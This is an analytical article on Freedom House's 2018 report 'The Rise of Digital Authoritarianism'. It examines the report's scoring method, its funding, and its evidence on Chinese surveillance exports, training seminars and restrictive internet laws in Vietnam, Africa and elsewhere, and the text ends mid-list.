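# Freedom House's 2018 report "The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism"

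## How the report was made and what it found

*Freedom on the Net* is a yearly country-by-country assessment of internet freedom published by Freedom House, a US nonprofit that has worked since 1941 to advance democracy and human rights. The 2018 edition, "The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism", appeared on 1 November. It rates 65 countries and includes an essay on the year's trends by Adrian Shahbaz, then Freedom House's research director for technology and democracy.

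Freedom House's summary booklet, *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018), opens with the claims that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the eighth year running and that a group of countries was moving towards the Chinese model of censorship and automated surveillance. The first claim is based on the scores, and the second on separate research into training, sales and laws.

### Freedom House and its funders

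Six donors paid for the 2018 edition: the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor; the Dutch foreign ministry; the New York Community Trust (a charitable foundation); Google; the Internet Society (a nonprofit that promotes an open internet); and Oath, the Verizon subsidiary that then owned Yahoo and AOL. In its *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018), Freedom House took sole responsibility for the content, which it said did not necessarily represent the donors' views.

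Such a disclaimer does little to show that the ratings are impartial. The US government, a rival of China, helped pay for the ratings, which put China last. Critics have long suspected Freedom House of rating countries friendly to the United States too favorably. The political scientist Nils Steiner tested that suspicion in the *Journal of Comparative Policy Analysis*, using Freedom House's democracy ratings, an older index than *Freedom on the Net*. Steiner compared these ratings with several other democracy indices. If Freedom House was impartial, the differences should have been unrelated to how close a country was to the United States.

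Freedom House's ratings for the Cold War years strongly and consistently favored countries with closer US ties, compared with what the other indices would predict. From 1989 on, the results were less consistent. In the manuscript version, *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores*, Steiner described the later bias as "smaller, but still existent". The pattern could also have arisen without bias if Freedom House measured democracy better than its competitors, because the United States keeps warmer relations with democracies. Steiner could not exclude this explanation, but thought it very implausible because the pattern held against several different indices.

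It is uncertain how much of this applies to 2018, because Steiner's later data mostly stop in 2000, Steiner warns against extending the result to recent ratings, and *Freedom on the Net* uses different questions. US funding is a reason to look harder at the scores of American allies and rivals, but it does not show that any particular score is wrong. Freedom House also marked the United States down in an edition that the State Department helped to fund. A slant of a few points matters much more for countries near a category boundary than for China, whose score would have to be off by 28 points before it moved up one category.

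### How a country got its score

More than 70 analysts worked on the 2018 edition, which covered 65 countries with 87% of the world's internet users. Freedom House picked the countries to represent different regions and types of government, so they are not a random sample. The scores cover June 2017 to May 2018.

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* describes the procedure for editions before 2025. Staff recruited and trained at least one researcher or organisation for each country to write a narrative report and propose draft scores. These contributors then attended regional meetings, where participants criticised and adjusted each other's drafts using common guidelines. Staff edited the reports and reviewed all the scores again to keep them comparable across countries. For 23 of the 65 countries, including China, Russia and Egypt, the analysts asked to remain anonymous.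 That is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from judging their expertise or independence.

The authors worked through 21 questions. In Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018 Checklist of Questions* (2018) these fall into three categories:

| Category | Questions | Maximum points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | 5 | 25 | Poor infrastructure, high prices, deliberate shutdowns, regulators without independence |
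| Limits on content | 8 | 35 | Blocked websites, forced deletion, self-censorship, manipulated discussion |
| Violations of user rights | 8 | 40 | Criminal penalties, arrests, surveillance, physical attacks, hacking |

In 2018, points counted against a country, and each question had its own range. Prohibitive prices could add at most 3 points, while blocking political content could add up to 6, as could arresting or prosecuting people for what they posted. The total was the country's internet freedom score, from 0 (most free) to 100 (least free). Countries scoring 0 to 30 were rated Free, 31 to 60 Partly Free, and 61 to 100 Not Free.

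The weights reflect a view of what internet freedom is. Access accounts for 25 points, and content and user rights together for 75, so a government that builds cheap, fast networks and then censors them will still score badly. Giving access more weight would produce a different ranking from the same facts. In *The politics of internet freedom rankings*, Lokot and Wijermars (2023) studied how such indexes came to define what they measure. They note that states accept the freedom to get online more widely than the freedom to say what one likes there, and that a Western-leaning perspective has dominated the definitions.

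Kenya scored 32, two points over the limit for Free, and dropped to Partly Free. Freedom House gave several reasons, and each fits a question on the checklist. Disinformation targeted voters around the August 2017 elections, which bears on the question about manipulated content (up to 4 points). A cybercrime law of May 2018 raised the maximum penalty for some false publications to ten years in prison, which bears on the question about criminal penalties (up to 4), although bloggers soon won a suspension of the disputed provisions. The authorities also kept arresting bloggers and ordinary users for criticising officials, which bears on the question about arrests (up to 6). One extra point on two or three such questions can move a country from Free to Partly Free.

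The labels are rougher than the scores. Hungary, at 29, was Free and the Philippines, at 31, was Partly Free, though two points is a small difference on a 100-point scale of expert judgment. Software that tests from outside whether a website loads gives results that others can check more easily, but it cannot detect self-censorship or a biased court, both of which the analysts had to weigh.

### The 2018 results

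Between June 2017 and May 2018, internet freedom declined in 26 countries, improved in 19 and did not change in 20. Most of the gains were minor. Freedom House rated 15 countries Free, 30 Partly Free and 20 Not Free. Estonia and Iceland shared the best score, 6. China had the worst, 88, followed by Iran at 85.

The phrase "eighth consecutive year" of decline sounds more sweeping than the count behind it, in which internet freedom declined in 26 countries and improved in 19. The count gives Estonia, with 1.2 million internet users, the same weight as India, with 425 million, and a one-point decline the same weight as a much larger one. Some declines were large, and Egypt and Sri Lanka fell furthest in 2018. Egyptian authorities blocked about 500 websites and arrested two women who had posted videos about sexual harassment. Sri Lanka shut down social media platforms for two days during communal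 riots in March. Over five years, Egypt's score rose from 60 to 72 and Ukraine's from 33 to 45, with higher scores meaning less freedom.

Elections contributed to many of the year's declines in internet freedom. In 12 of the 26 countries that declined, disinformation, censorship, technical attacks or arrests of government critics increased before a vote. The clearest gains also came from political change. Armenia rose to Free after protesters used social media and live-streaming in the revolution of April 2018, and the Gambia left the Not Free group after its longtime dictator, Yahya Jammeh, lost power.

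The United States declined too, though at 22 it stayed comfortably Free. Freedom House first cited the Federal Communications Commission's repeal of the rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some traffic over other traffic. Congress had also renewed Section 702 of the foreign intelligence surveillance law without reforming it. That section lets the government target foreigners abroad, which routinely results in the collection of Americans' communications too. Freedom House was also concerned about disinformation and hyperpartisan content before the 2018 midterm elections. None of these reasons involves China, and neither do many of the reasons for other countries' declines.

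### What the scores leave out

The scores describe what people in a country can do online and what happens to them when they do it. The checklist has no questions about where a government bought its equipment, who trained its officials, or what its companies sell abroad. China's score of 88 therefore reflects conditions inside China, not the country's surveillance exports. The scores also may not capture the use of facial-recognition cameras in countries that buy them, because the main surveillance question covers "internet and ICT activities", which does not clearly include cameras in the street.

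Freedom House compiled a separate table for its claims about exports, which shows, for instance, that 36 of the 65 countries had sent people to Chinese training seminars. The table covers January 2017 up to publication, so it begins five months before the scoring period and ends five months after it. The essay's count of 17 governments with new or proposed laws against "fake news" is also a separate tally, although such a law can raise a country's score through the question on criminal penalties. Freedom House did not test whether the countries with Chinese training or equipment lost more points than the rest.

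News coverage followed the essay. Lever's (2018) article for the agency AFP, *Chinese-style 'digital authoritarianism' grows globally*, opened with governments taking inspiration from China to suppress dissent. According to Lokot and Wijermars, the less a ranking changes from one year to the next, the more its publisher depends on the accompanying story to make news. This applied to the 2018 report, which found a net balance of seven countries in the eighth year of the same trend.

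### An older term

Shahbaz did not formally define "digital authoritarianism". He came closest when he described it in the essay as something promoted "as a way for governments to control their citizens through technology". China is the model, and the two main elements are extensive censorship and automated surveillance. He set no threshold and did not list the countries that qualify. A Not Free rating can't substitute for such a list, since a government can receive one for using older methods such as jailing bloggers.

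The phrase "digital authoritarianism" was already in use in Washington. On 26 April 2018, six months before the report, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights in China, held a hearing whose transcript was published as *Digital Authoritarianism and the Global Threat to Free Speech* (2018). The commission's chairman, Senator Marco Rubio, cited the previous edition of *Freedom on the Net*, in which China was the worst abuser of internet freedom for the third year in a row. The cochairman, Representative Christopher Smith, spoke of the Chinese government's attempt to "enforce and export a digital authoritarianism".

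The first witness was Sarah Cook, Freedom House's senior research analyst for East Asia. In her opening remarks she spoke mostly about controls inside China, where arrests over WeChat messages had increased since a cybersecurity law took effect in June 2017. She testified under the heading of "digital authoritarianism", so Freedom House did not invent the term for its report. The politicians at the hearing were already treating Chinese censorship as an export and used Freedom House's rankings as evidence.

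### The series since 2018

Freedom House reversed the scale in 2019, so 100 is now the best score. Subtracting a 2018 score from 100 makes it comparable with later scores. For example, China's 88 becomes 12, and the United States' 22 becomes 78. The boundaries between the categories did not change.

The latest edition, Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), came out in October and reports a 16th consecutive year of decline in internet freedom. China and Myanmar remain among the worst environments, Iran has joined them, and Estonia is the freest. The United States now scores 73, according to Hendrix and Jahangir's *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (2026). That is five points below its converted score for 2018 and four points above the top of the Partly Free range.

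The method behind these numbers is less thorough than it used to be. The US government was a major funder of the series for years, until the Trump administration cut its programmes for democracy and internet freedom abroad in 2025. CEPA's *Authoritarians Are Ramping Up Online Censorship* lists *Freedom on the Net* among the projects that lost funding in the freeze on foreign assistance. Freedom House then laid off staff. The 2025 edition still covered 72 countries, but staff took over the scoring and replaced the full country reports with summaries. The 2026 edition covers 38 countries with about 71% of internet users, its author, Kian Vesteinsson, explained at the launch event (Hendrix 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*). Staff again wrote the summaries, and they consulted independent experts on only some of the countries.

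All this makes comparisons over many years risky. In 2018 about a fifth of the world's internet users lived in countries that Freedom House rated Free, and Hendrix and Jahangir give the figure for 2026 as 9.1%. Some of that fall may be real, but Freedom House rated 27 fewer countries in the newer edition, and people in any free country it no longer rates are not counted.

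## Chinese training, network equipment and AI surveillance abroad

Freedom House's separate table on Chinese exports, "The World Is Buying What China Is Selling", lists 36 countries that sent people to training seminars, 38 with Chinese network equipment and 18 with Chinese AI surveillance. Freedom House presented all three as evidence that China was spreading its own model of internet control. The seminars support that claim best, and the network equipment barely supports it.

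### What earns a mark

A country has a mark for network equipment if Chinese companies installed internet or mobile networking equipment there. It has one for AI surveillance if it uses intelligent monitoring systems or facial recognition that Chinese companies developed. It has one for training if China hosted officials or prominent media staff from that country for seminars lasting several weeks on new media or information management.

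The marks do not show scale. A few cameras at one airport count as much as a national network, and one delegation of journalists counts as much as a yearly police course. One three-week seminar for senior media staff from Arab countries included guests from seven surveyed countries, enough to account for seven of the 36 training marks.

The booklet gives no source for individual marks. According to the nonprofit newsroom The World, Freedom House had reviewed Chinese state media articles and government press releases when it linked talks with Chinese officials to new laws in three countries. Such material is decent evidence that a visit or signing took place, but weaker evidence that anyone built the project. The World also wrote that Chinese companies "have provided or are set to provide" the technology, which suggests that some marks represent plans.

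The table and the essay do not always match. Shahbaz wrote that Chinese state companies were laying a fibre-optic link to Kyrgyzstan, but the table does not mark Kyrgyzstan for network equipment, perhaps because a cable to a country did not count as equipment installed in it.

Lu Kang, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the report's accusations "unprofessional and irresponsible" and said they had no basis in fact, The World reported. He did not say which facts were wrong.

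### Who the buyers were

The counts below group the marks by each country's 2018 rating. They exclude China because it is the supplier, which leaves 19 Not Free countries instead of 20. A higher average score means less internet freedom.

| Mark | Free (15 countries) | Partly Free (30) | Not Free (19) | Average score with the mark | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network equipment | 9 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 11 (58%) | 47 | 46 |
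| AI surveillance | 2 (13%) | 11 (37%) | 5 (26%) | 49 | 46 |
| Training seminars | 2 (13%) | 20 (67%) | 14 (74%) | 54 | 37 |

Chinese network equipment went to free and unfree countries at almost the same rate. The report lists Australia, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom among the recipients. Huawei was building a public Wi-Fi network in Mexico and a mobile network in Bangladesh, which people need to get online. A country with a Chinese-built network is therefore no more likely to censor the internet than one without.

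Freedom House separately worried that China could spy through networks. In WTOP's *China Expands Its Surveillance Model By Training Other Governments*, Freedom House's chairman, Michael Chertoff, spoke of hidden "technological backdoors". The Freedom House essay gave the example of the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and equipped with computers. In January 2018 the organisation's security staff reported that the system had been sending confidential data to Shanghai every day for five years. The essay does not mention that Chinese officials and the African Union's own leadership denied this. Even if the allegation is true, it concerns Chinese espionage against a foreign organisation rather than how African governments treat their citizens.

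The AI surveillance column is the most relevant to the report's title. Shahbaz wrote that Chinese firms had supplied surveillance tools "to governments that lack respect for human rights", and gave the figure of 18 countries in the next sentence. That description does not fit all 18. They include Germany, which had the fourth-best score in the survey, and Armenia, which had just become Free after a revolution, although the table does not show whether the old or the new government made the deal.

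The claim fits others on the list better. Uzbekistan, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Venezuela and Kazakhstan were all Not Free, and Azerbaijan missed that category by one point. But the largest group of buyers was Partly Free, with scores ranging from Azerbaijan's 60 to Kenya's 32, and the 18 buyers scored on average only about four points worse than the other countries. Free countries did buy less often, but with so few buyers, that gap could be due to chance.

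A mark also does not show how a government uses the technology. The same face-matching software can check passports at a border or identify people at a protest, and Freedom House did not record which use a buyer intended.

### The training seminars

Only the training counts lean clearly towards less free countries. Of the 15 Free countries, just Georgia and South Africa sent people for training. This may partly reflect income, since China aims its courses mainly at developing countries and most of the Free countries in the survey are rich.

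In November 2017 China held a two-week seminar on "cyberspace management" for officials from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The visitors toured the headquarters of a company involved in managing public opinion with big data, a field that included tools for tracking negative opinion in real time and a system for guiding opinion towards "positive energy". This is the report's best evidence that China was showing foreign officials how to control debate online.

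The other examples look more like public relations than instruction in censorship, though Beijing also benefits if journalists come home friendlier to it. Filipino media officials and journalists spent two weeks in China in May 2018 learning about new media and "socialist journalism with Chinese characteristics". Chinese outlets described a similar event for Thai media staff as a chance to learn about "the Chinese Dream" and China's development.

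Shahbaz acknowledged that "it is not always clear what transpires during such seminars". The essay pointed to restrictive laws that Vietnam, Uganda and Tanzania introduced after contact with China, but a law passed after a seminar is not necessarily a result of it.

In June 2024, the Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* provided better evidence of what the training covers. Its author, Niva Yau, obtained 1,691 files from China's Ministry of Commerce describing 795 courses for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022. The files give each course's aims, outline and instructors, and who was invited. About 21,000 people took part, presumably online because of the pandemic. Most courses lasted two or three weeks, like the seminars in the 2018 report.

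Yau classed about 25% of the courses as "clearly authoritarian", meaning they taught Chinese practices, such as state control of the media, that liberal democracies widely see as violating personal freedom. Another 10% were "potentially authoritarian", for instance because they covered technology that a state could also use for surveillance. The largest group, "others", made up 35% and included pest control, soybean production and preschool education.

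The technical courses also included political content. According to the Atlantic Council, even courses on beekeeping and bamboo forestry opened with the Communist Party's latest guiding principles. A course on port management for central and eastern European countries had sessions on China's economic reforms, its fight against poverty and its handling of Covid-19. In the prospectus for a 2024 seminar, AIBO, a Chinese academy that trains foreign officials, cites Xi Jinping Thought as guidance and promises to help developing countries by "sharing China's experience and programs".

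Yau had files from only one of at least eleven ministries and party departments that run such training. The sample left out the Ministry of Public Security, whose courses might matter more for surveillance. Yau also chose the categories and did not see the lectures. The study did not try to measure whether the training changed what governments did, and Yau called for research on that question.

Even so, the files make Freedom House's general point more credible, because they show that China teaches foreign officials methods of political control regularly and according to plan. They also show that the initiative often comes from China, whose embassies select and invite the participants. The files make the figure of 36 countries less surprising, too. By China's own count, more than 200,000 people attended around 7,000 courses between 2013 and 2018, so it would have been surprising if most developing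 countries had sent nobody.

### CloudWalk and Zimbabwe

The essay's most detailed example of AI surveillance is an agreement between Zimbabwe and CloudWalk, a facial recognition company from Guangzhou. Shahbaz wrote that Zimbabwe would get a national face database and monitoring system, and would send biometric data on millions of its people to China without giving them a say. CloudWalk would use the data to train its software to recognise darker skin.

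The two sides signed the broad framework agreement in the spring of 2018, around the time of President Emmerson Mnangagwa's first state visit to China. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* listed the areas it covered as financial services, security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, and the national database.

Few people outside the Chinese and Zimbabwean governments knew much about the agreements Mnangagwa made in China. In May 2018 the press freedom group MISA Zimbabwe called the details "sketchy". Its paper *Facial recognition technology and privacy rights* (2018) cites a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times as its source for the CloudWalk deal.

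CloudWalk had a clear commercial reason to want data on African faces, because facial recognition software trained mostly on Chinese faces makes more mistakes with others. Yao Zhiqiang of CloudWalk said in Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* that African and Asian faces differ in bone structure and features as well as colour, so the company needed enough data to adapt. More accurate software would sell better elsewhere, which was part of Freedom House's concern.

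Whether Zimbabwe ever sent the data is much less certain. In May 2018 CloudWalk was still waiting for Zimbabwe's database and was training its software on faces it had collected itself, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. Zimbabwe still had to build the cameras and network, and an upcoming election was delaying the project.

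Later accounts do not even agree on which faces were involved:

- In 2018 Yao spoke of a database that the government would hand over.
- In December 2021 the US Treasury, when it restricted American investment in CloudWalk, described a duty to send back images from the surveillance network itself. That is the account in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*.
- In June 2022 the faces were those of registered voters. The headline of Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* has CloudWalk already in possession of them, but the article under it only has the company "getting nearer".

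The anthropologist Yidi Zheng traced the story's origins in January 2026. In *Capturing the Face*, Zheng identifies the key source for the transfer as a Global Times interview with Yao, which has since disappeared from the newspaper's site and survives only in a web archive. CloudWalk no longer discusses training on Zimbabwean faces, at least in English. If this is the interview that Biometric Update quoted in 2018, it documents a planned transfer, with CloudWalk still waiting for the data. Freedom House's wording, that Zimbabwe "will send" the data, described the plan accurately. Later writers who treat the transfer as a fact go beyond the evidence.

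Travers, in *Algorithmic Coloniality* (2024), used press reports and official statements to piece together what equipment Chinese firms had supplied to Zimbabwe. A former presidential adviser confirmed that the country had received facial recognition cameras from CloudWalk. A Zimbabwean journalist reported in 2020 that the government was collecting data with donated Chinese cameras at airports, state facilities and border posts. Some of these probably came from Hikvision, another Chinese camera maker, which had signed its own agreement with Zimbabwe in 2018. Huawei disputed reports that it had been paid US$20 million for a national grid of facial recognition cameras. A national data centre, completed in partnership with the Chinese government, opened in Harare in February 2021.

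Travers also interviewed and surveyed Zimbabwean professionals, including a human rights lawyer. According to Zheng's summary, the cameras were not concentrated in high-crime areas and had not led to any convictions. Respondents said the targets were opposition politicians, civil society leaders and people who post about politics online. If they are right, this is the repression Freedom House warned of. But this is the judgment of a small group of experts, and nobody has published police records or contracts that would confirm it.

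By 2026 Harare had a working AI camera network, though it seems different from the one in the CloudWalk agreement. The Smart Traffic and Crime Management System monitors 20 sites at major junctions around the clock. It detects speeding, red-light running and drivers on their phones, and police officers check the footage before issuing a fine. According to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), the state telecoms company TelOne built the system.

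Officers in the control room can also use the system to watch for crimes and send a patrol car, and the government wants the cameras to track stolen vehicles in real time. In November the network was recording about 40,000 traffic violations a day, and the home affairs minister announced more cameras on highways and "where people live", according to The Zimbabwean's *Smart traffic cameras to spread to highways and residential areas* (2026). Neither article mentions CloudWalk or facial recognition. Face matching could be added later, largely through software, but there is no public evidence that this has happened. Eight years after the agreement, nobody has documented a finished national face-recognition system from CloudWalk.

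### Later counts and trade data

Later researchers counted many more countries than Freedom House did, partly because they looked beyond the 65 it covered. Travers cites figures from Steven Feldstein, whose index tracks which countries use AI surveillance and who supplies it. Feldstein found that Huawei supplied at least 50 countries in 2019, and that at least 97 countries used AI for public surveillance in 2022. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei's surveillance technology, mostly through "smart city" projects. Freedom House had marked four African countries as having AI surveillance technology from any Chinese company. These figures support the claim that China is a major supplier but, like the marks in the 2018 table, do not show how the technology affects people's freedom.

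The 2018 table also has no column for other sellers, so it cannot show whether China is unusual. In a 2024 Taipei Times article, the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese and American exports of facial recognition. They counted 238 Chinese deals and 211 American ones. China had sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57, a difference of about 46%, though the economists describe it as "roughly twice as many".

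China differs from other suppliers in who buys from it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, in its latest version (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found that undemocratic and weakly democratic countries import surveillance AI more readily than strong democracies do, and more often choose China as the supplier. The 2023 version found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technology from China, so the 2025 finding does not simply reflect poor or undemocratic countries buying Chinese goods of every kind. These results support Freedom House's claim about buyers better than its own 18 marks do.

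The study also shows that demand matters, since autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. In the Brookings version of *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, countries with little AI investment of their own were also notable buyers. A government that has just faced protests has its own reasons to buy this technology, whether or not Beijing is promoting a model. Supply matters too, because Chinese firms grew by filling orders from their own police and often gained access to large government datasets in the process.

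The evidence on the effect of these sales is thinner. Beraja and colleagues found that the imports coincide with a broader decline in the quality of a country's institutions, and concluded that China "may be" exporting its surveillance state. But unrest could lead a government both to buy cameras and to weaken its courts, in which case the institutions would have declined even without the cameras. To test whether the technology contributed, researchers would need to compare governments that faced similar unrest and differed only in whether they could get it.

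Censorship systems are closer to what *Freedom on the Net* scores, but the 2018 table has no column for them. In 2025, journalists and human rights groups published findings from a large leak of internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells equipment for filtering and monitoring a whole country's internet traffic. Such equipment has a far more direct link to repression than a phone network or a traffic camera. Geedge's foreign customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, all of which Freedom House had rated Not Free in 2018.

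## Laws on false news and on storing data at home

In Freedom House's *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, Shahbaz (2018) came closest to saying that Chinese training had changed another country's law when he discussed Vietnam. He wrote that Vietnamese officials attended a training in April 2017, and that in 2018 the country introduced a cybersecurity law that "closely mimics" China's. He suggested a link more loosely for Uganda and Tanzania. Most of what he wrote about new laws concerns governments that restrict speech in the name of fighting "fake news", or that make companies keep citizens' data inside the country, and has little to do with Chinese training.

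### How close Vietnam's law is to China's

Both laws use "cybersecurity" in a wide sense, which takes in hacking but also online speech that the ruling party considers subversive. In November 2017, while Vietnam's bill was waiting for a vote, The Vietnamese's *Vietnam’s Cybersecurity Draft Law* (2017) compared the fourth draft with the Chinese law and listed seven close similarities. Three of them affect ordinary users most:

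| Subject | China's law, in force from June 2017 | Vietnam's law, passed in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Local storage | Operators of "critical information infrastructure" keep personal and other important data in China | Online services keep data about Vietnamese users in Vietnam, and foreign companies open an office there |
| Content removal | Companies "immediately stop transmission" of banned content | Companies remove content within 24 hours of an official request |
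| User identification | Users register under their real names | In the draft, companies refuse service to anyone who withholds true personal details |

The Vietnamese storage and removal duties come from the final law, as the news report *Vietnam passes cybersecurity law despite privacy concerns* (2018) described them.

Vietnam's data storage requirement was arguably broader than China's. China's applied to critical infrastructure, though Sherman (2019) pointed out in *Vietnam’s Internet Control* that China defined that term broadly. Vietnam's applied to any online service that collected or processed data about users there, wherever the company was based, according to the lawyers' summary in IFLR's *10 things to know about the Cybersecurity Law in Vietnam*.

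China and Vietnam differ more in the platforms people can use than in the text of their laws. China blocks most large foreign platforms and has built its own replacements, while people in Vietnam can use Google, Facebook and YouTube. Bui and Lee (2023), in *Comparative Cybersecurity Law in Socialist Asia*, attribute part of the difference between the two systems to this technology. Vietnam has no substitutes of its own, so it has to tolerate some freedom online. Takedown rules also work differently in Vietnam because the government depends on foreign companies to obey them.

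### Whether the training mattered

The training came too late to explain why Vietnam wanted such a law. According to *The Vietnamese*, the National Assembly had reportedly put one on its agenda in July 2016, and the Ministry of Public Security set up its drafting team in late March 2017. Nguyen, Bui and Phung (2022), in *Human Right Concerns in Vietnam’s Cybersecurity Law*, trace the law's foundations further back, to a Communist Party resolution of 2012 and later directives on security and online media. Vietnam's government could also already filter the internet and take down political content, as Sherman noted.

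The training could still have influenced the wording. It took place within weeks of the drafting team being formed, and the ministry sent its draft to the government in June 2017, five days after China's law took effect. Shahbaz says the law was introduced in 2018, which obscures how close together these events were.

But the ministry could have borrowed from China without a seminar, since the Chinese law had been public since November 2016 and earlier drafts since 2015. The ministry openly said that it had studied the laws of China, Japan, the Czech Republic, South Korea and the United States. A writer for The Vietnamese compared the two texts and thought them almost identical, but stressed that there was no evidence of copying to point to. Two states with the same political system might well choose the same legal tools.

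Bui and Lee attribute the similarity between the two countries' laws partly to the direct spread of China's law to Vietnam, and more fundamentally to what the two states already had in common, including one-party socialist rule and the view that the state grants and limits rights. If they are right, China's law influenced Vietnam's, but Vietnam would probably have passed a restrictive law without it.

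Borrowing from foreign laws is also normal. Shahbaz wrote that data protection laws passed or proposed in Argentina, Brazil and Indonesia strongly resembled the European Union's, and he did not treat this as a threat. Showing that the training made a difference would require knowing who attended, what the Chinese hosts taught them and whether any of them worked on the draft, none of which Freedom House published.

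Vietnam also kept its distance from China in other ways. Freedom House's table marks Vietnam for Chinese training, but has no mark for Chinese network equipment or AI surveillance. In 2019, Vietnam was starting to build its 5G network without Huawei.

### Vietnam's rules in 2026

For years Vietnam only partly applied the storage rule to foreign companies. It did not issue the decree implementing the rule until August 2022. According to HKBAV, a Hong Kong business association in Vietnam, the decree covered every Vietnamese company, but covered a foreign company only if it met several conditions at once. In a 2026 report on a new draft decree, the Ministry of Public Security complained that it still lacked a way to make cross-border services store data in Vietnam for investigations.

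Vietnam has since tightened the law. MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025) reported that the National Assembly passed a revised version in December 2025 that keeps the requirements to store data and open an office in Vietnam. The revised law took effect on 1 July 2026.

A decree of 19 August requires online services to verify each account with a Vietnamese phone number or, failing that, a personal identification number or another legal form of electronic ID. Only verified accounts may post, share or comment. The police can demand a user's information within 24 hours, or within three hours in an emergency that threatens national security or human life. Companies must remove illegal content within 24 hours, or within six in a national security emergency, and keep activity logs for at least 12 months. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam issues new cybersecurity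 rules for domestic, foreign businesses* (2026) also reports that users can be suspended for up to 60 days for three illegal posts within 30 days, and for up to 180 days for ten within 90 days.

The revised law also bans more kinds of speech, including calls for boycotts that harm businesses and "causing division among the people". Alam (2026), in *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect*, reports that fines for individual users can reach 50 million dong (about US$1,900). Some recent cases were trivial. During a heatwave in June, the authorities fined someone 7.5 million dong (US$285) for joke photos of rice drying in the sun and bursting into popcorn, which they deemed false information. Kian Vesteinsson of Freedom House told Alam that the short deadlines push platforms to remove too much, because staff have little time to check whether a post breaks the law.

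Vietnam has moved closer to China on user identification since 2018, but it still relies on foreign platforms, and the ministry announced the popcorn fine on its Facebook page. Another law, on data security, will take effect in July 2027. It forbids sending the most sensitive category of data abroad without the prime minister's permission or another legal basis, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026).

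### Uganda and Tanzania

The evidence from Africa is much weaker. Shahbaz wrote that "increased activity by Chinese companies and officials in Africa" had preceded restrictive cybercrime and media laws in Uganda and Tanzania. He did not name the laws or describe any contact between their drafters and China. The World reported the claim as "discussions with Chinese officials", which is more specific than anything in the essay.

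Freedom House's table adds little evidence. It lists Uganda as having Chinese network equipment but not Chinese training, and it omits Tanzania, which was not among the 65 countries surveyed. Of the 16 African countries in the survey, 15 had the equipment, so it hardly sets Uganda apart, and almost any new internet law in Africa would have come after some Chinese activity.

Both governments were restricting online speech before the period Shahbaz described. Uganda passed its Computer Misuse Act in 2011, and Tanzania passed its Cybercrimes Act in 2015. In 2018 they went further. Tanzania required bloggers to buy a licence for roughly US$900, and Uganda introduced a daily tax on using social media. China may have encouraged either government, but Freedom House offered no evidence beyond the order of events.

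### Laws against false news

Shahbaz counted 17 countries that had passed or proposed laws restricting online media, with false news or online manipulation as the stated reason. He did not list the countries or separate laws in force from bills that might never pass. He also counted 13 countries that had prosecuted people for spreading false information in 2018.

Some of the 13 countries used older laws rather than new ones. In August 2018 police in Bangladesh arrested the activist Shahidul Alam a few hours after he criticised a crackdown on protesters in a live video on Facebook. They used the ICT Act of 2006, under which he faced up to seven years in prison. A Rwandan court sentenced the blogger Joseph Nkusi to ten years for inciting civil disobedience and spreading rumours. Nkusi had questioned the official account of the 1994 genocide and criticised the lack of political freedom. In Kazakhstan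 two news sites faced criminal charges after a former senior official complained about stories linking him to corruption. In each case the supposedly false statements were about the government or a former official.

Some governments instead treated popular social media users as media outlets. News organisations in many countries need a licence and can face penalties for inaccurate reporting. When a law extends those duties to individuals, officials can punish a critic for posting without a licence or getting a fact wrong, and do not have to show that the post caused harm. They can also use registration to identify who is behind an account.

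According to Shahbaz, Russia pioneered this approach in 2014 with a law that made popular bloggers register and answer for the accuracy of what they wrote. He gave the threshold as 3,000 visitors a month, but the law set it at 3,000 a day, so it covered far fewer bloggers than his figure implies. Russia abolished the register in 2017 and created a similar one in 2024 for social media accounts with more than 10,000 followers.

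Other governments had adopted versions of the idea by 2018. In January 2017 Iran asked the administrators of Telegram groups with more than 5,000 followers to register. That June, China began to ban some social media accounts from posting news without a permit. In July 2018 Cambodia ordered all websites to register with its information ministry and set prison terms of up to two years for false news. Egypt passed a law that summer requiring a licence for anyone with more than 5,000 followers. By Shahbaz's dates, China acted three years after Russia, which does not fit well with his opening claim that repressive governments were copying a Chinese model. At least some of these methods came from outside China, or from several governments that shared an interest in silencing critics.

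The best argument for laws against false rumours is that the rumours cause harm. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, users shared a video of a child being kidnapped, with a warning that 200 kidnappers were on their way. The video came from a Pakistani public-service announcement. Mobs killed at least two people they mistook for kidnappers. Indian authorities often responded to unrest by cutting off the internet, with more than 100 reported shutdowns in 2018. Shahbaz objected that a shutdown also stops people from correcting the rumour or checking on their families.

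Kenya and Malaysia were his examples of countries where courts and voters had held such laws back. Only one of them turned out that way for long:

- **Malaysia.** Voters removed the government that had passed a law against fake news just before the May 2018 election. The new prime minister had promised to repeal it, and parliament did so in 2019. In 2021, however, a later government used emergency powers to issue a temporary decree against false news about Covid-19 and the state of emergency.
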